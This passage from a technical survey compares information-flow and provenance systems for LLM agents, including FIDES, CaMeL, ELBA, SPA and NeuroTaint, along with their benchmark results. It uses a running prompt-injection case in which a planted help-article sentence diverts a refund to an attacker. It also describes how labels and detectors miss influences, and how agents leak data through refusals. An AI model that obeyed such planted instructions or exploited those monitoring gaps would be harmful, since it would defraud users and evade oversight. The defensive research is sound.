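If both runs always finish, the right side is zero and the untrusted text has no effect on the trusted outputs. If each run fails to finish 2% of the time, changing the untrusted text can change the probability of a given trusted outcome by at most two percentage points. A run that LLMbda halts over a policy violation counts as unfinished, so the bound is weak for an agent that is often blocked. Garby and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check their proofs, which cover the interpreter that calls the model.

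A guarantee like this would let an investigator rule sources out. If LLMbda had labelled the refund request as trusted, the untrusted article would have had no influence on it beyond the bound. An untrusted label would mean only that the system couldn't rule out the article's influence, not that the article had any. Ruling a source out also requires that the initial labels were correct and that nobody raised a label along the way. Programmers sometimes need to raise one, and LLMbda requires an explicit `endorse` step for this, which an investigator could look for in the program. Garby and colleagues contrast this with FIDES's exception for yes-or-no answers, where an investigator can't tell from a single run whether an accepted value was a harmless exception or a real leak.

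ELBA, the system presented in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), has the agent write programs in an existing language, Haskell, and runs only those that pass the language's type checker. In one test, the agent compiled bibliographies. Only the function that fetches entries from the computer science database DBLP could create a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and the function that writes the bibliography accepted only that type. With Claude Sonnet 5, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

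A shop could do the same for refunds by defining a type for account numbers that only a lookup in the customer's file can create. Any completed refund would then be evidence that its account number came from the file, even if the log didn't record it. This holds only if the type is sound and the payment service accepts refunds no other way.

ELBA handles information flow with LIO, an established Haskell library that lowers a computation's privileges as it reads less trusted data, as in Biba's low-water mark policy. A sub-agent can read an untrusted article in a separate computation and return a labelled result without affecting the main agent's label. Unlike the quarantined models in FIDES and CaMeL, the sub-agent can still call any tools that its lowered label allows.

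Girrens and Wang study agents that keep information between requests. In their example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday that contains an attacker's payment account, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed. Their system, SPA, has the planner write a complete plan from six kinds of step, and checks every flow in the plan before running anything. If a step depends on a condition, it takes the condition's label whichever branch runs, which avoids the gap in CaMeL's tracking. SPA saves each result with its label, a description and the request that produced it. Later planners receive the description but not the content, and when a plan retrieves the result, it still has its original label.

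Records like these would have helped in the attack on ChatGPT's stored memories, because an investigator could have used them to trace the memory back to the request that created it. The descriptions are less reliable than the labels, because the planner writes the descriptions while SPA computes the labels itself. This makes the descriptions what Wang and colleagues call declared records.

Santos-Grueiro focuses on the moment just before an action. His system, context-to-execution integrity, converts the proposed call into a standard form called the action manifest and ties every permission to it. Both the values in the call and the act of making it need authority. Before the tool runs, the system marks the permission to make the call as used in a ledger, so untrusted text can't trigger a repeat. In the refund case, permission for one $180 refund to one account wouldn't cover a second payment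 or a different account.

When the system lets a value from untrusted text into a protected field, it records the value's source, the field it may fill and the code that validated it. If the shop's refund had gone through under this system, an investigator could use the record to find the check that accepted the attacker's account number. That would be strong evidence of a fault in the harness, which is a kind of fault that labels on text usually can't reveal.

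### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Costa and colleagues used its 97 user tasks. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either.

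The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The ordinary GPT-4o agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model and the same checks, FIDES completed 61% and the ordinary agent 44%. The rules made many failures unavoidable, because some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

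The labels in this test were better than an operator could expect. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, which required knowing in advance where the attacks would appear. The policies were also looser than the strict rule above. For payments, the policies checked the label of the decision and ignored the labels of the arguments.

Zhou and colleagues, who built ELBA, compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, rerunning CaMeL with newer models. Because they were testing their own system, someone else should repeat the comparison. The table also includes FIDES results from the same environment.

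| System | Model | Slack tasks completed, no policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with label tracking | GPT-4o | 93% | 20% |
| Ordinary agent with label tracking | o1 | 88% | 17% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 64% | 48% |
| FIDES | o1 | 79% | 54% |
| CaMeL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71% | 24% |
| CaMeL | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 29% |
| CaMeL | GPT 5.4 | 81% | 24% |
| CaMeL | Claude Sonnet 5 | 62% | 19% |
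| ELBA | Claude Opus 4.7 | 86% | 48% |
| ELBA | Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 43% |
| ELBA | GPT 5.4 | 76% | 48% |
| ELBA | Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 38% |

There are only 21 Slack tasks, so each one is worth nearly five percentage points. The FIDES rows aren't directly comparable with the others because the policies differ. That probably explains why FIDES with GPT-4o, a much older model, completed more tasks under its checks than CaMeL did with any of the newer models.

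The benchmark's own attacks no longer distinguish between these systems. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, all four models resisted all 105 planted instructions in each attack setting, with or without policies. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case, in which any sub-agent that read a planted instruction received that text as its whole prompt. Without policies, the number of attacks ELBA resisted, out of 735, ranged from 425 with Claude Opus 4.7 to 621 with GPT 5.4. With policies, it resisted all 735 with every model.

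Other groups report a similar trade-off between security and task completion. On AgentDojo, SPA's checks reduced attack success to zero, but task success fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with several linked requests, the checks reduced attack success to 0.2%, and task success fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent on the banking tasks with its checks always on. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The noninterference theorem covers how labels spread, but an agent's policy can still allow a harmful action.

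The systems also take longer to run. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because CaMeL writes one program at the start, while ELBA keeps calling the model as data arrives. FIDES's queries to its quarantined model add time and tokens, but Costa and colleagues don't measure how much.

An operator who only wants evidence could keep the labels and switch off the blocking, which would avoid most of the lost work. For the ordinary agent, task success would be almost unchanged, since the harness can calculate a running label without changing what the model sees. But that label soon becomes the same for every action. FIDES produces more informative labels by hiding text from the planner, which makes some tasks harder even with the blocking off. The drop in task success was much smaller with o1 than with GPT-4o, so newer models may well lose less. With o1, it averaged 6.3% across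 all environments compared with an ordinary o1 agent.

### The refund case in FIDES and CaMeL

Suppose the shop labels its order database as trusted and its help articles as untrusted. Both systems normally treat the user's request as trusted. That default suits a personal assistant better than a shop, where a customer may be attempting fraud. The shop might therefore want to give customers' messages a separate label.

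In FIDES, the planner reads the customer's question and looks up the order. The result is trusted, so the planner sees that the parcel is late and cost $180. It then searches the help articles and receives a variable name in place of the text. It can query the quarantined model for the article's advice and pass the answer to the customer without reading it. The quarantined model may follow the planted sentence and write a misleading answer, but it can't issue a refund.

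If the planner instead opens the article, the context label becomes untrusted. If the model then follows the planted sentence and requests the refund, the policy check blocks the request.

Money could still reach the attacker if the shop had told its agent to compensate customers for late parcels. The planner might decide on a refund without reading the article, ask the quarantined model which account to use, and pass the answer to the payment tool as a variable. The decision would be trusted even though the account number was untrusted. The strict policy would block this call, but the payment policy in the AgentDojo tests would allow it because it does not check argument labels.

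In CaMeL, the privileged model would write a program from the customer's question, roughly like this:

`order = get_order(customer)`
`article = search_help("late parcel")`
`answer = ask_quarantined("Explain the delay", order, article)`
`reply(customer, answer)`

The program contains no refund call, and the planted sentence can't add one. If the shop's instructions had led the model to include a refund for late orders, the attacker would again need the program to take the account number from the article. The interpreter would then record the article as a source of that number, and the result would depend on whether the payment tool's policy checked that source.

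The table lists what an investigator could find after such a refund, if the operator had saved what each system keeps in memory during a run.

| Item | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Help article | Stored text, its label, and a variable name that identifies the tool, the call and the field | Stored text, its source and its permitted readers |
| Use of the article | Questions to the quarantined model, and any point where the planner opened the text | Questions to the quarantined model, and the lines of the program that use the article |
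| Decision to refund | Context label at the time of the request | The refund line in a program written before the article arrived, and any condition on that line |
| Account number | The variable passed to the payment tool, and its label | The recorded sources of the value |
| Policy check | The labels compared and the result | The capabilities compared, the tool's policy and the result |

From either set of records, an investigator could tell whether the decision to pay and the account number came from different places, which the shop's ordinary log can't show. For this to work well in FIDES, the labels would need to name sources. If they were only "trusted" and "untrusted", the investigator would have to trace the account number through the variable names.

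The designers built these systems to block actions, so an operator who wanted evidence would have to choose to save the labels, the hidden values and the exact policies in force. Because the checks also stop so much legitimate work, a blocked refund in the log would be weak evidence that anyone had planted an instruction. It would show only that untrusted text might have influenced the request.

Investigators would mostly deal with harmful actions that a system had allowed, and some of those would have trusted labels throughout. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines from the planner, which changed the password because one amount was large, without asking what the payment was for. The labels correctly show that the hidden text didn't reach the planner, so if the change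 had caused harm, an investigator could have set the subject lines aside. The investigator would still have had to work out whether the fault lay in the user's vague request, the operator's instructions or the model's judgement.

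## Why do labels spread to everything, or miss what mattered?

The labels on a harmful action can include a source that had no effect on it, or omit one that did. Engineers who want to block attacks worry mostly about omissions, since an extra label only leads them to block some legitimate work. Investigators have to worry about both errors, because extra labels add innocent parties to the list of suspects and a missing label leaves the culprit off it.

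### A harmless twin of the refund case

Suppose the shop's harness keeps a running label for the conversation. In this version of the refund case, the customer asks for a refund and supplies an account number, and the help article is genuine. The agent makes the same tool calls in the same order as before.

| Added to the prompt | Refund case | Harmless twin | Running label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
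| System prompt | Allows refunds up to $200 | The same | Operator |
| Customer's message | Asks where the parcel is | Asks for a refund to the customer's own account | Operator, customer |
| Order record | Late, $180 | The same | Operator, customer, order database |
| Help article | Contains the planted sentence | Genuine | Operator, customer, order database, help-centre editors |
| Refund request | $180 to the attacker | $180 to the customer | Operator, customer, order database, help-centre editors |

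The two refund requests have identical labels because the harness computes them from the channels, and the channels are the same. Bayes' rule gives the value of this evidence:

odds of an attack after seeing the label = odds before × P(label | attack) ÷ P(label | no attack)

If the agent would read the same four sources either way, the two probabilities are equal and the label doesn't change the odds. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, every piece of data in a long enough run has the label "everything".

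Within a single model call, the cautious rule is right most of the time. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied prompt templates from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the values inserted into a prompt had no visible effect on the output. One model made up plausible values from the surrounding code, and three others judged their effects. Label creep builds up because each output becomes an input to later calls and carries its unnecessary labels with it. Even a minor effect counts in these figures. If an article only determined the format of a reply, its label would be correct but of little use in explaining a payment.

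### Dependency explosion

Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins ran into this problem years earlier. An operating system can log every time a program opens a file, starts another program or contacts a server. Analysts join these events into a provenance graph and follow it backwards from the damage. *ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, 2018) describes a user whose browser loads a page that exploits an outdated Java plug-in, after which the browser writes a malicious program to disk. The analyst needs to know which page was responsible, but the browser received many inputs and wrote many outputs within a short time.

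Analysts use the same cautious rule as designers of agents. *HADES* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks in corporate networks, explains that they treat every output of a long-running process as dependent on all earlier inputs. This creates many false links, a problem called dependency explosion. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that a graph can exceed a million edges, and cites a survey in which managers of security products wanted 10 to 100 edges.

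One remedy is to split a long-running process into shorter units. HADES does this by logon session. A shop could similarly start a new conversation for each customer request, although stored memory would connect the conversations again.

Another remedy is to let labels expire. *Marlin* (2024), a system for detecting attacks in provenance graphs, removes a tag after a set time or a set number of steps. This would be risky for agents because planted instructions can keep working long after they arrive. In the attack on ChatGPT's memories, they kept working in later conversations, so an expiry rule could have deleted the label that led back to the original document. The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) raises the same objection to algorithmic filters in general, since attackers can wait a long time or add intermediate steps.

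According to the survey, finer-grained data collection is the only fundamental solution. Programmers can add it to a browser because the browser's source code shows where one task ends and another begins. A language model has no such code, so the remedies proposed for agents have to estimate what happened inside the model.

### Keeping only the influential labels

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of documents that the output needed. Their method starts with a prompt *x*, a set of documents *C* and the output *y* that the model wrote. It picks a less restrictive label *L′*, removes every document that this label doesn't cover, and measures how well the model would still have predicted *y*. It accepts *L′* if

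U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, documents covered by L′) ≤ λ

where *U* scores how well the model predicts the output and λ is a tolerance. The method then runs the model again on the remaining documents and delivers the new output in place of the old one.

This could distinguish the refund case from its twin. In the refund case, the model would almost certainly not produce the attacker's account number without the help article, so the article's label would stay. In the twin, the refund request would be about as likely without the article, so the label would probably be removed.

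However, the method's guarantee covers only the new output, which can't depend on the removed documents because the model never saw them on the second run. If the shop had sent the regenerated refund request, an investigator could rule out the removed documents as influences on it. The labels would give only an estimate of what influenced the original request, if the shop had sent that instead.

Those estimates were often wrong on realistic text. In tests on pairs of news articles, Siddiqui and colleagues found that 18.6% to 30.3% of the relaxed labels had dropped a source they should have kept. The method did better on short synthetic records, where it had to identify the right documents from a set of 14, which allows about 16,000 combinations. It was exactly right 86% of the time, compared with 2% to 13% when the model was asked which documents it had used. The models were from the Llama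 2 family, released in 2023, so current ones may give better estimates. Results also depended heavily on the tolerance, λ, so an investigator who sets it after an incident can partly determine which source is blamed.

### Labels with numbers

A label can also record how much a source influenced the output. Quantitative information flow, an older branch of security theory, treats a computation as a channel. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) explains that a model call's channel capacity can range from zero, where none of the input reaches the output, to full preservation, where all of it does.

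Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, compute such a number for each passage in a prompt. They consider small random changes to the passage's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and work out how much an observer could learn about those changes from the next token. The score is

½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here τ is the size of the random changes, and each λᵢ measures how sensitive the output is to changes in one direction. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the hiring agent does so. The hidden instruction scores 82 bits, the employer's criteria 27 and the remaining text 16.

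This does not mean two-thirds of the responsibility. The numbers depend on τ, and the proof that the score doesn't understate the true flow holds only as τ approaches zero. The proof therefore covers only tiny changes to the instruction's representation, whereas an investigator wants to know what the agent would have done without the instruction. Štorek and colleagues compare their method with others by how each ranks the passages, because the raw scores have no common scale.

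The score can also vanish when the model is certain. Xu and colleagues prove that the sum of the λᵢ is at most

2(1 − p) × ‖J‖²

where *p* is the probability of the most likely token and ‖J‖ measures how strongly the passage affects the model's raw scores for the possible tokens. At 99.9% certainty, the first factor is 0.002, even if a different passage would have reversed the decision. Certainty is common: in one output in five, the model Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens.

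When Xu and colleagues tested the most confident fifth of outputs, the GIF score for the next token ranked a used input above an unused one 49% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding up the score over 32 tokens raised this to between 63% and 75%. Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall in finding planted instructions and private data on agent benchmarks. The two groups measured different things, and Xu and colleagues were testing their own version of a rival method. Still, the choice to call a refund tool is short, and a model may well make it with near certainty, so a low score doesn't show that the help article had no influence.

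Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to compute the next one. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output and measures how strongly each attention head, one of many parallel units, attends to each input. Models attend to a lot of text that doesn't influence their output, so a classifier trained on labelled examples then predicts which inputs influenced it. A threshold set on other labelled examples keeps the average share of missed influences below a chosen level.

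With that level at 1%, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. On recorded AgentDojo runs by a Qwen3-8B agent, it removed half of the label creep and missed 3.9% of the real influences. All 34 tool calls that carried out an attack kept an untrusted label, so an integrity policy would still have blocked them.

These results are good for an operator who wants fewer false alarms, but less helpful for deciding a single case. The miss rate is an average over cases like those used to set the threshold, and an incident reaches an investigator because it was unusual. Misses are also more common where they would do the most harm. When Xu and colleagues set the tool to miss 5% of influences overall on Qwen3-8B, it missed 10.1% among the most confident outputs. Errors also add up over a run. If a label has to survive 20 calls and each has an independent 1% chance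 of dropping it, the chance of losing it is 18%.

Better measurements of attention wouldn't remove this limit. Xu and colleagues construct an attention head that gives an input about two billionths of its attention, even though changing that input reverses the output. They found nothing so extreme in their data, but the construction shows that a low attention score doesn't rule out influence. An investigator could use the scores to decide which source to examine first, but not to rule out the lowest-scoring sources.

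### Smaller units

Finer labels help when ordinary software moves the data. If the harness copies an account number into the refund request without the model rewriting it, as FIDES can, the number keeps its own label, which would be "help article" in the refund case and "customer" in the twin. Once the model has read the text, labelling each sentence of the prompt separately just gives the cautious rule a longer list of sources to attach to every output, unless someone estimates which sentences mattered.

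Very small units can also make those estimates worse. If two help articles contain the same planted sentence, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both can look harmless. When Xu and colleagues added two extra copies of a value to the prompt, a method that removed one passage at a time ranked the original value above an irrelevant passage only 54% to 69% of the time, down from at least 93% without the copies. An investigator would do better to group copies of the same text and test them as one source.

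### Influence without content

The cautious label can include every source only if the harness also counts implicit flows, where data affects whether an action happens without being copied into it. Suppose the shop's agent decides whether to pay a refund based on a yes-or-no answer drawn from the help article. The amount and the account can both come from trusted records, so without implicit flows their labels won't include the article.

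The rule for conditions that Girrens and Wang use in SPA would give the article's label to the refund and to every other step that depends on the same answer. This catches flows that would otherwise be missed, but it adds to label creep. Leaving out the condition's label gives tidier records, but Garby and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. This is usually the case in agents, because they turn text into actions.

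A refusal can also influence an agent. When a security check blocks a tool call, the call returns no data, but the agent usually learns that it failed and perhaps why. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how an agent can infer protected information from such a refusal and reveal it in a later call that looks harmless. Ordinary taint tracking misses this flow because the blocked call returned no data to label.

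A refused tool call can matter to an investigation even when there is no attacker. Suppose a payment tool rejects a $240 refund because it exceeds the $200 limit, and the agent then issues two refunds of $120. Neither request contains anything from the rejection, but the rejection best explains why there are two. If the log records only successful calls, an investigator would see two refunds for one order with no apparent reason for the split.

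Chinaei's system records each refusal as an event in the provenance graph and automatically links it to the next tool call. This deliberately creates too many links, since the next call may have nothing to do with the refusal. It might also miss an effect that first appears several calls later, if no data connects that effect to the refusal. In Chinaei's evaluation, the system blocked all three attack scenarios, while a simpler tracker missed all three. But three scenarios built to illustrate the problem are weak evidence of how often it occurs or how many harmless calls the links would flag.

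For evidence, a simpler measure would cover much of the gap. The harness can label the refusal notice like any other message, listing the rule that fired, the request it blocked and any data the rule used. The running label would then include the refusal for the rest of the conversation, but this would also increase label creep.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) found in tests of personal assistants that an agent can convey information even through the actions it doesn't take. To detect this, an investigator would need a record of the agent's options, such as the full list of items it could have changed.

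### What coarse labels can rule out

A cautious label can be strong evidence that a source didn't influence an action, even though it is poor evidence that one did. If the harness labels everything that enters the context and never drops a label, a source missing from an action's label can't have influenced that action during the run. In the refund case, the label contains neither memory nor another agent, so the investigator can rule out both. The investigator can also rule out every help article the agent didn't retrieve and anything it read only after requesting the refund.

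This reasoning depends more on complete labels than on precise ones. Labels have to cover tool descriptions, refusal notices and any system messages the model's supplier inserts, and memory has to keep the labels of whatever went into it. A single unlabelled route can make an exclusion wrong, and the label would not show the mistake.

If a system removes the labels of sources it estimates had little influence, a missing label no longer shows that the source was absent. An operator can avoid this by recording every source and storing any influence scores in a separate field.

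Exclusion is more useful when there are several incidents to compare. Suppose the shop finds 30 refunds to the same unknown account, and the help article appears in the labels of only 22. The article can't explain the other eight, so the investigator would look for a source common to them, such as a second planted document. If the only sources their labels share are the system prompt and the tool descriptions, the investigator would examine those texts, the harness and the payment service.

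## Can the source of an action be reconstructed from logs afterwards?

Some investigators will have no labels because the operator never ran a system that made them. They will still have the trace, which contains the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results. In the refund case, an investigator could search the trace for the attacker's account number and find it in the help article almost at once. The search is harder if the model reworded the planted text, if the text only changed which tool the agent called, or if the agent read it days earlier and kept it in memory. Several research groups have built software for these harder searches, and their tests give some idea of how often it picks the wrong source.

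### NeuroTaint

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that goes through the record of a run and reports which sources reached which sinks. The operator lists the source tools, such as web search or reading email, and the sink tools, such as sending email or executing code.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph of the run. Each node is a tool call, stored with its arguments, its session and labels for the sources that influenced it. Each edge carries a label from one call to a later one. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it. At the end of the session, it writes the graph to disk. In one test case, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on day 1, and on day 4 a user asks it for an operations report. The agent retrieves the forecast along with its labels, so the graph connects the report to the original document.

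A connection in the graph shows only that the forecast could have affected the report. To find out whether it did, NeuroTaint compares the text of each connected source with the arguments of the sink call. It has four ways of doing this and starts with the one that needs the least computation.

The least demanding method uses a canary, a unique random code that NeuroTaint appends to whatever a source tool returns. If the code turns up in the arguments of a sink call, the model must have copied it from the tool's output. But the method misses cases where the model copies only part of the output, such as an account number, without the code.

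NeuroTaint then looks for the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of elements that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed:

score = length of longest common subsequence ÷ length of shorter text

A score of 0.15 is normally enough for a flag. Cai and colleagues set this threshold low because call arguments tend to be short, but short arguments also match by accident. The attacker's account number would match the help article in full, as it should, but the refund amount of 180 would also match any article that mentions a 180-day return period.

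To catch text that the model has reworded, NeuroTaint uses a small language model to convert the source and the argument into embeddings, **a** and **b**, and measures the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The usual threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text from memory or document retrieval. A planted sentence in a long web page barely changes the page's embedding, so the last comparison splits the source into fragments of a few sentences and checks each one.

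If all four comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for an implicit flow. It replaces the source's text with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and gives a language model both versions of the agent's history. The model predicts whether the agent would have made the same call without the source. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports an influence and the model's stated confidence. When several sources could have influenced a call, NeuroTaint replaces them one at a time and reports the one with the highest score.

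Cai and colleagues illustrate this probe with a poisoned search result containing an instruction for the agent to upload all its results to an outside server before running any code. The agent then calls an upload tool it would not otherwise have used. The example is imperfect because the server's address appears in both the search result and the call, so an ordinary text search would have found the connection.

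NeuroTaint also has to be set up in advance. The canary must be in the text before the model reads it, and the labels must be stored whenever the agent saves something to memory. An investigator who starts from an ordinary trace can still run the text comparisons and the probe, but would have to reconstruct any link through memory from whatever the memory system kept.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labels flows from sources to sinks in agent runs, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks, and half of the scenarios contain a real flow. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model and counted a flow as detected if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three runs. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, the label-based system that Costa and colleagues built to block actions.

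| System | Real flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of real flows that the system flags. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES. In this test, FIDES treats a path from a source tool to a sink tool as strong evidence of a flow, which explains most of its false alarms. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a problem with the set-up than a weakness of labels. Without those four, its F1 would be about 0.58. The two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, which label unsafe actions rather than flows.

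NeuroTaint's errors fell mostly into a few types of scenario.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint's errors |
|---|---|---|
| No flow: source and sink both appear | 140 | 1 false alarm |
| No flow: clean run | 40 | None |
| No flow: source and action share a topic | 14 | 14 false alarms |
| No flow: model could have known the content already | 6 | 1 false alarm |
| Flow: reworded over several steps | 42 | 7 missed |
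| Flow: across sessions or agents | 30 | 2 missed |
| Flow: borderline similarity in meaning | 3 | 1 missed |
| Flow: implicit | 40 | 3 missed |
| Flow: all other types | 85 | None |

NeuroTaint did worst on sources that shared a topic with the action, wrongly flagging all 14. An investigator would often face this problem, since an agent working on one task mostly reads about one subject. Suppose the shop's agent had retrieved five help articles on late parcels, and the planted sentence in one of them had made it send an email about the late parcel. All five articles would resemble the email, so NeuroTaint might well flag the other four too.

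NeuroTaint's recall was much lower when stronger models ran the agents. It was 93.5% with GPT-4.1 mini and 90.5% with GPT-4.1, but 52.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this drop may come from how TaintBench labels flows, so it doesn't necessarily mean that NeuroTaint got worse at finding them. TaintBench counts a scenario as a real flow if the planted text was meant to reach the sink. If the agent ignores the text, no flow takes place, but the benchmark still records a miss when NeuroTaint correctly reports nothing. Cai and colleagues think stronger models stop some attacks before the agent reaches the sink. Measuring how much of the drop this explains would require labeling each run instead of each scenario.

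NeuroTaint's false alarm rate may be higher in practice than on the benchmark. Cai and colleagues raised the threshold for similar embeddings from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these are the benchmark's harmless scenarios, the change made NeuroTaint less likely to raise a flag in exactly the cases where a flag would be wrong. An investigator wouldn't know in advance which cases were harmless, so they couldn't raise the threshold only for those.

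The same group built both the detector and the benchmark, and two of its members checked the scenario templates. Wang and colleagues list NeuroTaint among the unrefereed preprints in their survey, and found no benchmark that tests an agent's complete provenance chain. The probe also needs independent checking, because it relies on a model to predict what the agent would have done instead of rerunning the agent. That prediction may be least reliable when the agent has just behaved unexpectedly.

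### How much one flag proves

NeuroTaint's false alarm rate on TaintBench was 16 in 200, or 8%. Half the scenarios contained a real flow, which made the flags look more reliable than they would be in routine use. Suppose an operator runs NeuroTaint over 10,000 cases, and 1% of them contain a real flow from an untrusted source. It would flag about 94 of the 100 real flows and 792 of the 9,900 harmless cases. A flag would therefore be right about 11% of the time:

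(0.01 × 0.935) ÷ (0.01 × 0.935 + 0.99 × 0.08) ≈ 0.11

The result depends heavily on the base rate and the kind of harmless case. Without the 14 scenarios on a shared topic, the false alarm rate would be 2 in 186, or about 1.1%.

| Share of cases with a real flow | Chance a flag is right, 8% false alarms | Chance a flag is right, 1.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 47% |
| 10% | 56% | 91% |
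| 50% | 92% | 99% |

An investigator who already has a harmful action and a short list of sources starts from a higher base rate than an operator who screens every run. But the investigator also has to test each source on the list. If the 8% applied independently to 20 innocent sources, the chance of accusing at least one of them would be

1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81%

At a false-positive rate of 1.1%, the chance of at least one false accusation among the 20 sources would be about 19% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because sources on the same topic tend to resemble the same action. If all 20 were articles about late parcels, the investigator should expect several false accusations at once. TaintBench doesn't measure this directly. Cai and colleagues score each scenario as a whole, so their figures don't measure how often NeuroTaint picks the right source out of several.

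A second check can remove some false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios, it rejected all 16 false alarms, along with 8 real flows. But the researchers had told it to assume that a flow existed and decide only whether the action was unsafe. That would work well on a benchmark whose false alarms mostly involve harmless actions. An investigator starts with an action that did harm, so judging whether it was unsafe can't help identify which source caused it.

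### Checking whether the record supports the action

NeuroTaint looks for influence, but a source can influence an action without justifying it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which checks whether a tool call is justified before the agent makes it. An investigator could presumably run the same checks on a stored trace. ProvenanceGuard focuses on honest mistakes, such as sending Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him.

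ProvenanceGuard checks calls to tools that can change something outside the agent and skips tools that only look things up. A language model judges whether the tool's documentation fits the step the agent is trying to carry out. It then judges whether each argument follows from the user's request or from earlier tool results. The match needn't be exact, so a payment of $1,700 has support if the user owes two months' rent at $850. Finally, a model looks for other actions that the record would support equally well. If a user says only "handle it", the agent could pay a request or decline it, so ProvenanceGuard blocks the call and the agent should ask the user. The model doesn't see the agent's chosen action during this check, so it can't simply find reasons to approve it.

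She and her colleagues tested it with 11 language models on runs from two benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench supplied tasks with missing information, and WorkBench supplied office tasks. One comparison method asked a model in a single prompt whether the call was misaligned, and another put all the provenance questions into a single prompt.

| Average over 11 models | Plain prompt | Provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
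|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Asking about provenance clearly helped, even in a single prompt, but the gains were less consistent with strong models. On WorkBench, GPT-5 missed 2.3% of misaligned runs with the plain prompt and 7.4% as part of ProvenanceGuard, although with the plain prompt it also flagged 45% of successful runs. The false alarm rate on aligned runs is uncertain because there were only 34, and She et al. warn against reading much into the lack of a significant difference in that rate.

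ProvenanceGuard might well approve the refund to the attacker. The account number comes from the help article, an earlier tool result, so it has support in the record. The choice of tool could also pass, because the working system takes the step from the agent's own plan and checks only whether the tool suits it. If the planted sentence had already changed the plan to "refund the delayed order", the refund tool would suit it. The formal definition is stricter. It requires the step to contribute to the user's request, and a refund doesn't help answer "Where is my parcel?" The search for alternative actions might still stop the call. She et al. acknowledge that a bad plan can make a bad action look justified, and they don't claim to handle prompt injection.

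The method is more promising for uninstructed actions. Suppose the shop's agent had refunded the customer $300 when every text in the trace gave the price as $180. A check for support would find no origin for the $300, which would suggest that it came from the model or a fault in the harness. The check wouldn't help with an offensive sentence in an email, because ProvenanceGuard excludes free-form text that the agent is supposed to compose. An investigator might also have to guess the agent's plan. Neither benchmark recorded the plans, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 reconstruct them from the traces.

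### Audit graphs

Both of these checks need information about the tools, the memory and the order of events, which operators often keep in separate logs. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this information in one graph called Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists a piece of software's components.

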